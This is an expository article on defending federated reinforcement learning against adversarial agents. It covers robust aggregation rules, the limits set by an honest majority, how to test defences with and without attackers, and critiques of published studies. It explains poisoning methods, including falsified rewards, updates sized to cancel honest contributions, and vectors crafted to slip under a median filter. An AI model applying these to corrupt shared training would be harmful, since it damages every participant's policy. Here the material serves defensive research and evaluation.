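# Defending federated reinforcement learning against adversarial agents, and what the defences cost when no one attacks

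## How agents train a policy together, and how one of them can spoil it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The method needs a great deal of experience. Fan, Ma and colleagues, in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the example of a hospital that wants to learn treatment decisions. It has only as many records as admissions, and confidentiality keeps it from pooling them with other hospitals' records. Federated reinforcement learning lets many agents (hospitals, robots, vehicles) learn together without sharing their raw experience. Each agent acts in its own copy of the environment and sends a central server only a numerical summary, called an update. The server combines the updates into one shared policy.

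When N agents send independent estimates of equal quality, the error of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so averaging the estimates of a hundred agents cuts the error to a tenth of a single agent's. Each agent therefore needs only about 1/N of the samples it would need alone to reach the same accuracy, which is called linear speedup. But every agent also influences the policy they all share, so one that sends false updates can ruin the policy for all of them.

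### Policies, returns and gradients

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, τ, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

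R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

In large problems the policy is a neural network or some other formula with adjustable parameters θ. Training then means looking for parameters with a high expected return, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where the average runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. Policy-gradient methods climb this function with the help of an identity:

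∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ | θ) ]

Here p(τ | θ) is the probability of the trajectory under the policy. The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and points in the direction of steepest improvement. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so ∇ log p(τ | θ) reduces to a sum of the terms ∇ log π(a | s) over the steps of the trajectory, which an agent can compute without knowing these probabilities. The agent runs a batch of trajectories, multiplies each return by the corresponding sum and averages the results. A step along this estimate makes the actions in high-return trajectories more probable. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a refinement called GPOMDP, which credits each reward only to the actions taken up to that moment.

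Other methods learn values instead of adjusting a policy directly. The action-value function

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and follows a given policy from then on. The action values of the best policy, Q⋆, satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · max Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the next actions a′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An agent that knows Q⋆ behaves optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. Q-learning approaches Q⋆ by repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation to a table of estimated values. Each exact application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ.

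### One round of training

In Fan and colleagues' scheme, each round begins when the server broadcasts the current policy parameters θ to all N agents. Each agent runs that policy in its own copy of the environment, collects a batch of trajectories, and sends the server a gradient estimate computed from them. An undefended server averages the N estimates, moves θ a small step in that direction, and broadcasts the updated parameters. The agents don't communicate with each other, and they don't send their trajectories to the server.

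Schemes differ in what the agents send to the server. In *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021), each agent improves its own copy of the parameters and sends that copy. The server returns to each agent a weighted mixture of its own parameters and the others', with weights that approach 1/N as training goes on. In *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), agents send estimates of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the server updates its table of action values once per batch. In all these schemes, the server merges the agents' vectors, and a false update does its harm at that step.

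### What one false update does to an average

Suppose ten agents each report how far the server should move a single parameter. Nine send 1 and the tenth sends −100. If the server takes the mean, it moves the parameter by (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, even though nine of the ten agents sent a positive number. Using the median instead would move it by 1.

An adversarial agent can make the average of the updates equal any value it chooses. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this in one line. To make the mean of N updates equal U, the agent sends NU minus the sum of the other updates. In the example, sending −19 makes the mean exactly −1, so the policy moves in the opposite direction to the one the honest agents intended. The proof covers every weighted average with fixed, non-zero weights. A server could prevent the attack by giving the adversarial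 agent a weight of zero, but it would have to know which agent that was.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines can cause a significant loss even by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect. When Anwar and Raychowdhury compare two attacks that do equal damage, they prefer the one with smaller vectors because it is more likely to go unnoticed.

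Most of the theory assumes the worst case, called the Byzantine model after a classic problem in distributed computing. An adversarial agent may send any vector. It knows the learning algorithm, the server's aggregation rule and the honest agents' data, and it may coordinate with other adversarial agents. Fan and colleagues also let it behave honestly in some rounds. The server is trustworthy but doesn't know which agents are adversarial. Real faults, such as a broken sensor or a hospital's inaccurate records, are often milder, and a guarantee against the worst case also covers them.

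Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that some federated systems use for privacy, can rule this model out because it reveals only the combined update to the server. For such systems, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, assume a weaker adversary that can corrupt its update but must follow the aggregation protocol. They write that a robust rule of their kind is provably impossible without that restriction.

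### Rules that replace the mean

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with an aggregate that no small group of agents can move far. Immunity alone is easy to achieve. As Yin and colleagues remark, a server that always outputs zero is safe from every attack but learns nothing. Two quantities therefore matter: the attack loss, which is the harm adversaries do to a defended system, and the clean cost, which is the harm the defence itself does when every agent is honest.

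One numerical example can illustrate the standard rules. Four honest agents send the two-parameter updates (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), whose mean is (2, 2). A fifth, adversarial agent sends (42, −38).

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The first coordinates, sorted, are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 42, so their median is 3. The second coordinates are −38, 1, 1, 3 and 3, so their median is 1.

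The *trimmed mean* also works one coordinate at a time. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the N − 2f that remain. With f = 1, the first coordinate becomes the average of 1, 3 and 3, and the second the average of 1, 1 and 3. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean depends on a declared budget, because someone has to choose f in advance.

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, an update a thousand units away pulls on this point no harder than an update one unit away. The median has no simple formula, so programs approximate it step by step.

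*Krum*, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by summing the squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then outputs the update with the lowest score. Here it uses two neighbours. Each of the four honest updates scores 4 + 4 = 8, and the adversarial one scores 6,244. Krum breaks the tie among the honest updates by choosing the one from the agent with the lowest number.

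| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (10, −6) | 11.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 1) | 1.4 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (2.33, 1.67) | 0.5 |
| Geometric median | (2.58, 1.42) | 0.8 |
| Krum, f = 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

The four robust rules would rank differently with other numbers, but the gap between all of them and the mean carries over to other cases.

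Krum compares each update only with its near neighbours because colluding agents can defeat a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose eight honest agents send 1, one adversarial agent sends −89 and its accomplice sends −9. The −89 pulls the mean of the ten updates to −9, the same value the accomplice sent. The accomplice's total is 8 × 10² + 80² = 7,200, while each honest agent's is 90² + 10² = 8,200, so the simpler rule chooses −9. Krum, with f = 2, counts only the six nearest neighbours. Every honest update then scores 0 and the accomplice's scores 600, so Krum chooses an honest update.

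The original Krum requires 2f + 2 < N. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) both prove that a small change in the number of neighbours relaxes this to f < N/2. A more serious weakness is that Krum keeps only one update, so it loses the precision that comes from averaging. MultiKrum, which practitioners have long preferred, averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example, m = 4 recovers (2, 2) exactly. The 2022 proof also covers MultiKrum with the same small change, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that their bounds on MultiKrum's worst-case error are never worse than those for Krum. Another rule, minimum diameter averaging, takes the mean of the most tightly packed group of N − f updates. It also gives (2, 2) here, but with 100 agents and f = 10 a direct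 search would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

### Why half is the limit

All of these rules need an honest majority, and so would any other rule. Suppose five of ten agents send +1 and the other five send −1. The true answer is +1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the last five are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so a deterministic rule must give the same output, which cannot be close to both answers. Choosing at random does not help, because whatever the odds, the server will be right at most half the time in at least one of the cases. The adversarial agents can also widen the gap between the two answers as far as they like by behaving as honest agents would if a more distant answer were true. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) gives the general result that once at least half the agents are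 adversarial (f ≥ N/2), no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed distance of the honest optimum.

Protection weakens well before that point. Pillutla and colleagues use a classical bound on the geometric median. If a fraction α of the agents are adversarial and every honest update lies within a distance r of the true gradient, the median lies within 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) times r of that gradient. The factor is 2.25 when a tenth of the agents are adversarial, 6 at 40 per cent and 51 at 49 per cent. Bareilles and colleagues give a lower bound for all robust rules. When f of N agents are adversarial, the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean is at least f/(N − 2f) times the variance of the honest updates. For ten agents, this minimum is one eighth of the variance with one adversary and twice the variance with four.

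An honest majority may not be enough either, if the honest agents have different objectives. Liu and colleagues show that an algorithm can come within a chosen distance of the honest optimum only if those objectives overlap enough. For any group of N − f honest agents, removing up to f of them must not move the group's optimum by more than that distance. Agents in very different environments fail this condition, and an adversary can then pass for an honest agent in unusual circumstances.

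To withstand an adversarial majority, the server needs information that does not come from the agents. Yin and colleagues mention two approaches from statistics: semi-verified learning, which adds a small amount of data known to be good, and list-decodable learning, which produces a short list of answers, at least one of them near the truth. In reinforcement learning, the server could collect trajectories from its own copy of the environment. The server of Fan and colleagues does collect some, but to reduce noise rather than to counter an adversarial majority. Ganesh and colleagues object that federated learning does not generally permit this because of the risk to privacy.

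### A stationary point can be a bad policy

Some methods in this field are guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, whose expected return is within ε of the best attainable. Others have a weaker guarantee, that they reach a stationary point, where the gradient of the expected return J(θ) is close to zero. Fan and colleagues require the squared length of ∇J(θ) to be at most ε. If J had a single smooth peak, a small enough gradient would mean that the parameters were near the best setting, but J usually has a more complicated shape, so a stationary point may be far from optimal.

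An example with one state and two actions shows that a policy can be nearly stationary but far from optimal. The actions give rewards of 1 and 10, and the policy chooses the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected return is 1 + 9p, and its slope with respect to θ is 9p(1 − p). At θ = −10, p is about 0.000045, so the slope is about 0.0004 and its square is less than one millionth. By the usual test this policy is stationary to high accuracy, but its expected return is about 1.0004 when 10 is possible.

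An adversarial agent that pushes the policy onto this plateau once could then stop attacking, because an honest agent there tries the better action only about once in 22,000 attempts and so has almost nothing to report. A proof that training ends at a stationary point does not rule this out. Fan and colleagues prove this weaker kind of convergence. Ganesh and colleagues aim to bound the distance from the best return, which requires the added assumption that the family of policies is expressive enough.

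### Why reinforcement learning is harder to defend

Robust aggregation was developed in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples that exist before training starts. Honest updates differ in supervised learning because each agent holds a different sample, but they differ more in reinforcement learning. A single trajectory depends on a long chain of random actions and transitions, and one lucky reward can change the whole gradient estimate. Maity and Mitra stress that even agents in identical environments visit each state and action a different number of times, so the server can receive quite different reports from honest agents. This variance lets an adversary send a false update that could pass for an unlucky honest one, and Fan and colleagues note that conventional defences fail against attacks that exploit it.

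Larger batches make false reports harder to hide, because averaging over B independent trajectories divides the spread of honest reports by √B. But halving the spread takes four times the experience, which is slow and expensive to collect from a physical robot or a clinic. Simply replacing the mean with a robust rule is not always enough. Maity and Mitra warn that when the honest reports are noisy enough, the adversaries' influence can persist as a constant bias however long training runs.

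The data also change with the policy. In supervised learning, a corrupted update leaves the training examples intact, so honest agents can compute sound corrections from them in the next round. In reinforcement learning, the next batch of trajectories comes from the corrupted policy. If an attack has trained the shared policy to keep a robot in one corner of a building, every honest robot then collects experience of that corner and sends accurate gradients based on it. Trajectories from before the attack help only partly, because they come from a policy that is no longer in use. The same mismatch also occurs without an attack. In the method of Fan and colleagues, the server uses fresh trajectories from its current policy to estimate the gradient at the policy that began the round, so it has to reweight each trajectory by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. Ganesh and colleagues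 object that the accompanying proof assumes a limit on the variance of these weights, which nobody can verify in practice.

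## How a defence is tested with and without attackers

Noisy trajectories and unlucky starts lower a policy's return even when every agent is honest, so the return of a defended system under attack is hard to interpret by itself. A high return may reflect a strong defence, a weak attack or an easy task. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs at least four training runs: plain averaging and the defended system, each trained once with only honest agents and once with some adversarial ones.

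### Four runs and two reference runs

The returns in this table are invented.

| | Clean run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 | 5 |
| Defended system | 92 | 90 |

The clean cost is the gap in the first column, 100 − 92 = 8 points. The attack loss is the gap in the bottom row, 92 − 90 = 2 points, or about 2 per cent of the defended system's clean return. Researchers who publish only the bottom row can truthfully write that adversaries reduce their system's return by about 2 per cent, but readers can't tell from that row that the defence had already reduced it by 8 points before any attack.

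Whether the defence is worth losing 8 points depends on how likely an attack is. If the probability of an attack is q, the average return is 100 − 95q with plain averaging and 92 − 2q with the defence, so the defence does better on average once q exceeds 8/93, or about 9 per cent. An operator who cannot tolerate even one ruined policy would accept the 8-point loss even if an attack were much less likely than that.

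The declared budget f has to be the same in the defended runs with and without attackers. A trimmed mean with f = 3 discards six honest values per parameter in a clean run. If an experimenter resets f to 0 for that run, the rule becomes the plain mean, and the run can't show how much trimming harms learning when no one attacks. Any episodes used to check agents should count towards the defence's training experience. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review, warns that it is hard to separate a method's contribution from the effect of better settings, so both systems should get the same search over learning rates and thresholds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises using several runs per setting even during that search.

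Two reference runs help to interpret the four returns. In one, each agent learns alone. If a lone agent in the example reached 91, the honest agents would do better to leave the attacked federation, which reached 90. Fan and colleagues plot this reference. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, both of their undefended federations did worse than a single agent when three of the ten agents were adversarial.

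In the other reference run, the server averages only the honest agents' updates. This is possible only in an experiment, where the experimenter knows which agents are honest. The run separates the damage done by adversaries' updates from the effect of having fewer useful updates. With three adversaries among ten agents, even a perfect filter would leave only seven useful updates, and the error of their average would be √(10/7), or about 1.2, times the error of an average of ten.

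Published tests often omit one of the four cases in the table. In their main comparison without attackers, Fan and colleagues compare their defended federation with single agents that use undefended methods. This measures the benefit of collaboration, but not how much the defence reduces performance when no one attacks. Anwar and Raychowdhury test all four cases on a drone-navigation task, which the next section covers.

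### What the scores leave out

Most experiments report the average return over a number of test episodes. Some tasks cap this score, commonly at 500 points in Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. If plain averaging and a defended system both reach 500 without attackers, their scores show no loss from the defence, even if the defended system needed twice as much experience. Agents federate to reduce the experience they need, and a final score can miss a defence's effect on that. A fair report also gives the number of trajectories each system needed to reach a fixed return.

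Anwar and Raychowdhury use two measures closer to the task. The win ratio is the share of attempts in which an agent reaches the goal of a maze, however long its route. Mean safe flight is the average distance a drone covers before it crashes. The drone has no destination, so a policy that circles safely in a wide hall scores as well as one that explores the building. Both measures are averages over the honest agents' environments, so they can hide a failure in one of them. For example, flights of 1,500, 1,500 and 0 metres have the same mean as three flights of 1,000 metres.

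They also express attack success relative to a clean run:

attack success = 1 − (score with the adversary ÷ score without it)

They call this the probability of a successful attack, but it is a proportional loss, and it is negative whenever an attacked run does better than the clean one. It also depends on which clean run is used as the denominator. In the invented example, the attack on the defended system has a success of 10 per cent relative to the clean run of plain averaging, but only 2 per cent relative to the defended system's own clean run, because the second figure leaves out the performance the defence loses when no one attacks.

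For methods that learn action values, experimenters can measure the worst-case error in Q, which is the largest gap between the learned value and Q⋆ over all states and actions. This reveals damage in states that test episodes rarely visit. But it requires knowing Q⋆, which limits it to small environments, and it only loosely indicates how well the policy performs. If no value is off by more than e, a policy that always takes the highest-valued action loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) in return. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.5, that bound is 10, but the actual loss is zero if the best action still has the highest learned value in every state.

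### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The simplest adversarial agents send *random parameters*, as a broken device might. Fan and colleagues also test agents that ignore the server's policy, act at random and compute a gradient from those trajectories. This is more like a hardware fault than sabotage, but on Half Cheetah it was the failure that stopped both undefended federations from converging at all.

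*Reversed updates* push the policy against the direction of honest agents' updates. An adversary can reverse its gradient or train a policy for low reward. The second approach depends on the adversary's environment resembling those of the other agents. In Anwar and Raychowdhury's mazes, where agents often see different states, it sometimes did less harm than random parameters.

With *falsified rewards or environments*, an agent follows the training procedure but learns from false experience. The agent's owner may be innocent, since an outsider can falsify the experience by tampering with a sensor.

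In an *adaptive attack*, the adversary takes the server's aggregation rule into account and looks for the most damaging update that the rule will accept.

A defence's real attack loss is the loss under the worst attack that its adversaries could mount. A test on a fixed list of attacks covers only the worst one on the list, so apart from sampling error, it can only underestimate the real loss. Suppose a filter discards every update more than 2 units from the median and averages the rest. If an attack sends vectors 50 units away, the filter discards them all and the measured loss is close to zero. But if three in ten agents are adversarial and send updates 1.9 units away, all in the same direction, the filter accepts every one and the average moves by almost 0.6 of a unit per round. This shift accumulates over many rounds, whereas honest errors largely cancel because they point in different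 directions.

Fan and colleagues designed an attack on their own filter in which three colluding agents in ten knew the filtering rule in full. It made performance only marginally worse. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the same defence against a later attack that optimises the direction of the false updates. With 30 per cent of 30 agents adversarial and able to see every agent's update, the attack cut the return on Cart Pole from 500 to 101.4. When the adversaries could see only their own updates, the return was 242.6, so a test should also specify what the attacker knows.

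Running plain averaging under attack shows how much harm the attack does when there is no defence. In the drone task, random and reversed attacks reduced the undefended system's flight distance by less than 6 per cent, so any system would look robust against them, with or without a defence.

### A study of falsified rewards

In *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) examined how much damage one agent can do by falsifying only its rewards. The agent collects real experience, alters the rewards and trains on the altered data. It does not know the environment's transition probabilities. The altered sequence of rewards must stay within a fixed distance of the true one, called the attack budget. This budget is 1 in the main experiments, the largest reward for a single action in Cart Pole, and 100 in a second set.

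The agents use either a basic policy-gradient method or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate values. The server averages the critics as well as the policies, so an adversary can attack through either. Each experiment has 200 rounds of five local training steps, and the server's policy runs for 100 test episodes after every round. The results are averages over five independent training runs, each with a different random seed.

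With the small budget, one adversarial agent could spoil only small federations. Against the policy-gradient method, it succeeded in federations of up to four agents in Cart Pole and in Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and up to three in two other tasks. Against PPO the limit was also three or four agents, but the damage appeared sooner. The study plots only the largest federations that the attack could spoil. Ma and colleagues also tried random changes to the rewards and an adapted version of an earlier attack on single learners. Neither did much damage to the PPO federations, so an experimenter who tried only those two attacks might have judged the federations safe.

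The share of adversaries mattered more than their number. In Cart Pole, the attack kept working as the federation grew from 4 to 100 agents, provided that the proportion of adversaries stayed the same. With the budget of 100, a single adversary could harm a federation of 100 agents. A theorem in the study also suggests that the share matters. It covers plain averaging with one local training step and an attack in the latest round only, and it guarantees a drop in the shared objective if the budget is small enough and the gradients meet a further condition. If the theorem's other constants stay fixed, the largest guaranteed drop is proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of agents, so doubling N divides the drop by four.

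The study's test of a defence is much weaker evidence. In this defence, the server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes and weights it by its share of the total reward. This reduced the harm in Cart Pole, Hopper and a walking task but failed in Half Cheetah. The test used only two agents, one of them adversarial, to give the attacker as much power as possible. Running its own episodes gives the server the outside information that a defence needs once half the agents are adversarial. Ma and colleagues fault other defences for giving the server access to local environments, but their own defence also needs an environment in which to run the policies.

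The weighting rule can also favour worse policies when rewards are negative. If two policies average −10 and −5, their shares of the total are 2/3 and 1/3, so the worse policy gets the larger weight. Half Cheetah penalises the robot for effort, so weak policies can score below zero there, which may have contributed to the failure. The comparison has only three runs: the undefended system with and without an attack, and the defended system under attack. It therefore can't show whether, or how much, the rule does harm without an adversary.

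### How many runs a small clean cost needs

A collapse from 100 to 5 is visible in a handful of runs. A clean cost of a few points is much harder to see, because two runs of the same system can differ by more than that. Let σ be the standard deviation of the final score from one seed to another. The difference between the means of two groups of n runs then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). At 5 per cent significance, a test reports a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these units. For a true gap Δ to pass that mark four times in five, which is 80 per cent power, it has to be 0.84 units larger still. Solving Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n) for n gives:

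n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

If scores vary by 10 per cent and the clean cost is 2 per cent, then n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 100/4 = 392, so the experimenter needs about 390 runs each of plain averaging and the defended system. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the same formula to language model training. Scores there vary by about 5 points, so detecting a 2-point gap takes 99 runs, about a quarter as many.

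The formula also gives the smallest gap that a given number of runs can reliably detect when σ is 10 per cent:

| Runs per system | Smallest gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 392 | 2% |

The top three rows cover normal practice, which the review of control problems puts at 5 to 20 seeds. Ma and colleagues used 5 and Fan and colleagues 10; Anwar and Raychowdhury give no number. More test episodes do not make up for missing runs, because a hundred episodes measure one trained policy precisely but don't show how a second training run would have ended. Five to twenty seeds are enough to show that an attack ruins plain averaging, but detecting even the 8-point loss in clean runs in the invented example would take 25 runs per system. When researchers with ten seeds write that a defence performs "comparably" in a clean run, the 95 per cent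 interval around the difference may extend about 9 points either way.

The assumed spread of 10 per cent is not pessimistic. In *GzDRL* (2026), a toolkit for training in a robot simulator, the final return on a drone-hovering task varied by 7 per cent across five seeds. Even that spread would require about 195 runs per system. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran two versions of one algorithm five times each on Half Cheetah and found standard deviations of 38 and 20 per cent of the mean. At those levels the formula requires roughly 5,700 and 1,600 runs per system. Few groups could carry out even 390. Anwar and Raychowdhury's drone training took 35 hours on one graphics card, and 784 such runs would occupy it for more than three years.

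Small samples can also show differences that do not exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of a single configuration into two groups of five and found a difference between them with p = 0.0016. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs from the same program as if they came from different algorithms. One set was significantly better according to both Welch's t-test and a bootstrap interval, which is calculated by resampling the observed runs. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and Fan and colleagues calculated their bootstrap intervals from ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, often prefers the bootstrap because scores tend to be skewed. The two recommendations are compatible if there are enough runs. Each additional comparison adds another chance of error. Testing four attacks in three environments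 gives twelve comparisons, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is 46 per cent. Dividing the threshold by twelve corrects for this but requires still more runs.

Extra seeds reduce uncertainty faster on some tasks than on others. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of eight environments and found that three were too few to rank the methods. The average confidence interval narrowed from about 40 per cent at three seeds to 22 per cent at five, and at ten it still ranged from about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks to 30 per cent on the hardest. *CRAX* reports little benefit from using more than five seeds on most tasks. Five is reasonable for ranking methods that differ widely, but even the narrowest of these intervals is too wide to detect a 2 per cent drop in performance when no one attacks.

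Reducing the spread usually takes less computation than adding runs, because n depends on σ². In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which concerns repeated tests of finished AI agents, about 9 runs per agent are enough to detect a 2 per cent gain, because the scores vary much less. In training, an experimenter can start both systems from the same seeds and initial policies, as Fan and colleagues did, and analyse the difference within each pair. If paired scores had a correlation of 0.9, about 39 pairs could replace 392 runs per system. The correlation may be far lower in practice, because the two systems collect different data once their first updates differ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating the spread of the paired differences from a pilot of about ten seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate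 the spread.

Runs with and without attackers may need different summary statistics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging to limit the effect of a few unusual seeds. This works well for measuring how much performance a defence loses when no one attacks. Under attack, however, the worst quarter may contain the runs in which the adversary succeeded. If a defence scores 90 in eight runs and 5 in the other two, the interquartile mean is 90 even though one policy in five is useless. The ordinary mean is 73.

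## Testing each agent's policy in other agents' environments

A server that receives only a policy's parameters has no environment in which to test it. Anwar and Raychowdhury therefore have the agents test one another's policies. Their method, ComA-FedRL (communication adaptive federated reinforcement learning), keeps plain averaging, but the server accepts updates less often from agents whose policies do badly in other agents' environments. The test measures how well a policy performs, so an honest agent with unusual parameters can pass if its policy works well in those environments.

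### How ComA-FedRL slows a suspect

At first, each agent learns only from its own environment. Every eight episodes, the server collects the policies and redistributes them at random so that each agent receives another agent's policy. The recipient runs this policy and reports the total reward. The method relies on the agents' tasks being related. A policy that an honest agent learned in one maze should do at least somewhat better than a random policy in another, while a poisoned policy should do badly.

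At the end of this period, the server averages the reports on each policy and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Agents above the threshold get a short communication interval, and agents below it get a long one. The server then merges parameters as usual, but each agent takes part only in episodes whose number is a multiple of its interval. Whenever all the agents are due in the same episode, the server distributes the policies for testing again, adds the new reports to the old ones and reclassifies every agent. If an agent falls below the threshold again, the server doubles its interval.

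Anwar and Raychowdhury slow suspects instead of expelling them because a suspect may be honest. In one of their maze experiments, the server wrongly flagged an honest agent early in training, and later tests cleared it. Expulsion would have made the mistake permanent. But slowing limits only how often an adversary contributes, not how much damage one contribution can do. The server still takes a plain average, so an agent that contributes only once in 64 episodes can set the average to any value in that episode. Anwar and Raychowdhury prove no bound on this damage.

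The printed pseudocode differs from this description. It doubles a repeat suspect's interval, then resets it to the standard long interval on the next line, so the interval never grows. If the short interval is 8 episodes, the long one is 32, and sharing begins after episode 600 of 1,000, an agent that fails every test would contribute 13 times under the pseudocode. Under the rule in the text, with one doubling after each new test, it would contribute three times, in episodes 608, 640 and 768. An honest agent that failed the same three tests would have no further chance to clear itself, because training would end before its next turn.

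The printed algorithm has two more problems besides the missing "else". Its main loop updates the intervals in every episode, even when there has been no new test. If the doubling worked, an interval of 32 would exceed the length of the whole run after five episodes, which amounts to expulsion. The printed average also includes every agent's parameters, but slowing has its intended effect only if the server leaves out agents that are not due. Anwar and Raychowdhury don't state which version produced their results.

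### Twelve mazes and four buildings

The strongest attack in the paper's experiments is AdAMInG (adversarial attack by minimising information gain), which the paper introduces. The adversary remembers the parameters it last sent and the parameters the server returned. It uses these to estimate what the honest agents contributed, then sends roughly the opposite. This pushes the merged parameters towards zero and the policy towards choosing every action with equal probability. The adversary needs no experience of its own.

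In the maze task, twelve agents each learn in a different 10 × 10 grid, and one of them is adversarial. Each agent sees only the four neighbouring cells and must reach a goal without entering a forbidden cell. To cancel the other agents' parameters completely, the adversary must send false parameters N − 1 times the usual size, or 11 times with twelve agents. At that size, all three attacks eliminated more than 96 per cent of the undefended system's wins. At normal size, AdAMInG still eliminated 98 per cent, about twice as much as sending random parameters or a policy trained for low reward. With ComA-FedRL, Anwar and Raychowdhury report attack success "as low as" under 10 per cent, so it is unclear whether all three attacks stayed below that figure.

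The drone task has four agents, one of them adversarial, in four simulated buildings. A neural network uses a single camera image to choose among 25 flight actions. The table gives the mean distance flown before a crash, in metres.

| | No adversary | AdAMInG | Policy trained for low reward | Random parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,137 | 6 | 1,076 | 1,098 |
| ComA-FedRL | 1,156 | 1,042 | 1,028 | 1,134 |

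The table shows no performance loss from ComA-FedRL when there is no adversary, as the defended drones flew 19 metres further than the undefended ones. Under one attack, the undefended drones flew only 6 metres, while the defended ones flew 1,042. Against the policy trained for low reward, however, drones using ComA-FedRL flew 48 metres less than those using plain averaging, which has no defence.

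Anwar and Raychowdhury state that attack success in the drone task was below 10 per cent with ComA-FedRL. Whether that is true depends on the clean run used for comparison:

| Attack on ComA-FedRL | Loss relative to plain averaging's clean run | Loss relative to ComA-FedRL's clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AdAMInG | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Policy trained for low reward | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Random parameters | 0.3% | 1.9% |

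In both the preprint and a later workshop version, which adds Zishen Wan as an author, Anwar and Raychowdhury write that ComA-FedRL "works equally well with and without adversaries". The drone figures show a loss of about a tenth under two of the three attacks. The claim holds for all three attacks only when the baseline is plain averaging's run without adversaries. Measured against ComA-FedRL's own run without adversaries, the loss exceeds the limit for one attack.

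They report no repeated training runs or error bars for these distances. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 per cent between training runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 14 per cent, or 160 metres. The 19-metre advantage and the 48-metre disadvantage are both well within that variation. Only the increase from 6 metres to 1,042 is too large for the random seed to plausibly explain.

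### When a tester lies

An adversarial agent also tests other agents' policies, and it can lie about the results. Anwar and Raychowdhury assume that the adversary cannot tell whose policy it is running and therefore always reports a return of −1. This lowers the averages of honest agents.

Suppose an honest policy truly scores 0.5 in every other environment and there is one liar. Of the N − 1 agents that may test the policy, N − 2 report 0.5 and one reports −1. The expected average is:

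[(N − 2) × 0.5 − 1] / (N − 1) = 0.5 − 1.5/(N − 1)

With 12 agents this is about 0.36, but with 4 agents it is 0. A threshold of 0.2 would clear the honest agents in the larger federation and slow all of them in the smaller one, although their policies are equally good. The threshold therefore has to depend on N and on the expected number of liars. Anwar and Raychowdhury ran experiments with 4, 8 and 12 agents but don't give their thresholds or explain how to choose one.

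This penalty doesn't apply to the adversary's own average, because a lone liar never tests its own policy. If the adversarial policy truly scores −0.5 elsewhere, that is also its expected average, and a threshold has to fall between −0.5 and the honest average. That gap would be 1 without lies, but the liar narrows it to 0.86 with 12 agents and to 0.5 with 4.

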